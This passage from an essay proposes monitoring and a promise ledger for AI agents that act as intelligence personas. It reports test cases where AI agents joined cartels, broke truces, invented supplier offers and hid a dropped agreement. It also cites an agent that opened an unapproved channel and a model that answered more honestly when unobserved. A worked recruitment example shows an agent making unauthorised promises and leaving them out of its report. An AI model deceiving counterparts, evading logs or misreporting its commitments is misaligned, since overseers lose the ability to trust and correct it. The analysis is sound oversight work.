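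The problem extends beyond Fable 5. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels in other tests, though less often than earlier Claude models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In July 2026 Andon Labs set GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 against one another. According to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol undercut them by lowering its own price to $2.14.

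Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements. It also invented offers from competing suppliers in negotiations. TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises technology news, adds that Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi for a week.

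These broken truces matter for a promise ledger because an agent may make a promise it does not intend to keep, or forget it once the conversation moves on. The manager waiting for a visa will blame Nora either way, so the ledger should record what the agent promised even if nobody expects the service to pay.

The tests show offers and exchanges, but they can't establish whether the agents would have hidden side deals from their own side, because the agents had no officer to report each agreement to. The agents also bargained with other AI agents in a simulation, under instructions that rewarded only relative profit and never prohibited collusion. A persona agent whose record forbids a promise might be more careful.

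Real businesses would provide better evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with six language models and more than 500 human users, and lists deception and scamming customers among the behaviours the company watches for. But selling snacks is very different from recruiting a source. A closer test would give an agent a list of permitted promises and a simulated source who keeps asking for more, then count the forbidden promises the agent makes and the promises it leaves out of its report.

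### Where the comparison with human officers fails

Ames and Force wanted money, which investigators could trace, but Nora's agent may not be seeking anything for itself. Suppose its task is to recruit the manager, who won't agree unless somebody protects him. The agent can promise him that protection. Because it receives no payment, its accounts look clean, and payment tracing would miss the deal until the manager tried to collect on the promise.

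Overseers have one large advantage with an agent, because a service can keep every word that Nora sends and receives. Nobody recorded what Ames said at lunch, so investigators had to reconstruct it from documents, surveillance and his own later account. If Nora strikes such a deal, the log will contain the offer, the reply and the exchange, and the monitor can compare them with the report within minutes.

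The log is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach the manager. Force dealt with Ulbricht in writing, but his colleagues' record didn't include the messages he sent as French Maid. An agent that can open a new account could create the same gap, as the AISI agent did when it invented a second programmer. The gateway therefore has to block unapproved accounts as well as record the approved ones.

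Even a complete log needs interpretation. Ames and the KGB both knew they had a deal, but Nora's agent might write something reassuring without meaning to offer anything, while the manager reads it as a commitment and risks his job on it. He does not know an intelligence service is involved, but he believes Nora or her consultancy owes him something, and the service will have to deal with the consequences. An honest agent might leave the promise out of its report because it does not think it made one.

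Warnings of future checks may also affect AI agents differently from people, and it is unclear whether they would deter an agent. Ames said he might not have begun spying if he had known he would face a polygraph test the next year. He passed the test in May 1986, although he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. The examiner accepted his explanation that he was worried about such an approach in Rome. If Ames's account is true, knowing about the test in advance might have deterred him, even though the test itself failed to catch him.

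Asking the agent about its promises takes little effort and is sometimes useful. Anthropic says that in the rare cases where Mythos 5 reported suspected wrongdoing to authorities without permission, it tended not to cover this up and was usually honest when users questioned it. But in tests based on its break-in, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what it said depended partly on who it thought was listening. An officer can use the agent's answer about a promise to the manager to decide where to look in the log, but should not close the inquiry on the basis of that answer.

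Ames's case also shows how one bargain can lead to another. He said that in the weeks after the first payment, he realised he had crossed a line and could not go back. An AI agent may not feel this way, but the outsider can still use its first promise to demand a second. If the manager threatens to break off contact unless Nora confirms the visa, an agent that wants to save the recruitment has a reason to make the promise firmer. A hostile service that controlled the manager could apply this pressure deliberately.

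### A recruitment, line by line

Suppose Henrik, one of the three managers, has already sold Nora two market reports for €400 each. An officer then approves an attempt to recruit him, in which the agent may ask for an unpublished list of March's tanker cargoes and offer another €400. The other limits in Nora's record still apply. This payment would bring Henrik's total to the €1,200 maximum, so the agent could not offer him more if he hesitated.

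Henrik has complained that his company ignores sanctions. After Nora asks for the list, he wants to know what will happen if his employer finds out. A little later he mentions that his brother has been waiting months for a visa. The table gives the lines the agent drafts for Nora and what the monitor should do with each.

| Nora's line | What Henrik could now expect | What the monitor should do |
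|---|---|---|
| "You've watched them break the rules for years. I'd find that hard." | Nothing beyond sympathy | Send it |
| "My client would pay €400 for the March cargo list." | €400 for the list | Send it and enter the offer in the ledger |
| "Nobody has ever traced a report back to the person who wrote it." | That he is unlikely to get caught | Hold it, because no approval covers the claim |
| "We look after the people who help us." | Help if his employer finds out | Hold it, because the record rules out protection |
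| "I know someone who deals with visas. Let's get March done first." | Help with the visa once he sends the list | Block it and alert an officer |
| "The list is here. You've kept your side, and I'll keep mine." | The visa, which Nora now seems to owe him | Block it and treat the whole conversation as a possible side deal |

The opening line uses Henrik's resentment to persuade him. A stricter record might forbid that tactic, but the line gives him no reason to expect anything. The next line is an ordinary offer with a price and a clear exchange, so the monitor can check it against the limit and let it through.

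The claim about tracing is harder to classify because it promises no future action. But Henrik is deciding whether to take a risk, and the agent is telling him, without evidence, that the risk is small. If his employer catches him, he will reasonably feel that Nora misled him about what he asked. The approval to lie about her career doesn't cover this claim.

Persuasion becomes an unauthorised commitment when Nora writes, "We look after the people who help us." A search for offers of payments or visas would miss this sentence. It would mean very little if Henrik had just thanked her for a lunch recommendation. But he is frightened and has asked her about losing his job, so he can fairly conclude from her answer that she will help him if he sends the list and gets into trouble.

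The monitor can therefore assess what a reasonable person in Henrik's position would now expect if he did as Nora asked. One way is to give a separate model only the messages Henrik has seen and have it list his expectations. Software would then compare the list with the ledger and the approvals. This is a proposal, and the model would probably mistake some friendly messages for promises.

The word "first" makes the cargo list a condition for whatever comes next, which undermines any argument that the agent's line about visas only said it knew somebody. Even without that word, raising the visa in the middle of a negotiation would suggest a connection. When Henrik sends the list and Nora says she will keep her side, the agent has confirmed that there was a bargain.

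Suppose no monitor had stopped these messages, and the agent then reported, "Henrik supplied the March list for €400. He raised his brother's visa, and I gave no undertaking." An officer reading only this report would see a successful recruitment within budget. The agent may even regard the report as accurate, since it never wrote that it would obtain a visa. An officer who compared the report with the ledger would find two unapproved expectations, protection and the visa.

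Nora could have given Henrik a permitted answer to his question: "I can pay you for the list, but I couldn't help if your employer found out." He might well refuse, and the recruitment would fail. If the service scores the agent only on how many people it recruits, this answer will look like a mistake. The officer should count a failed recruitment after an honest answer as an acceptable result, or the agent will have a reason to prefer the vague assurance.

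The officer could also decide that Henrik is worth protecting. In that case, someone with authority should approve the promise before Nora makes it, and the ledger should name the person responsible for keeping it. The agent can wait a few hours for that decision and, as Nora, tell Henrik that she needs to ask her client.

If the agent has already sent Henrik the assurance, an officer has to correct it clearly or decide to honour it, preferably before Henrik sends the list. Deleting the message or telling the agent to stop will not change what he believes. Once he has sent the list, a correction may frighten him, and he may have taken the risk only because of the promise. The service should then consider what it owes him, even though nobody authorised the agent to make the promise.
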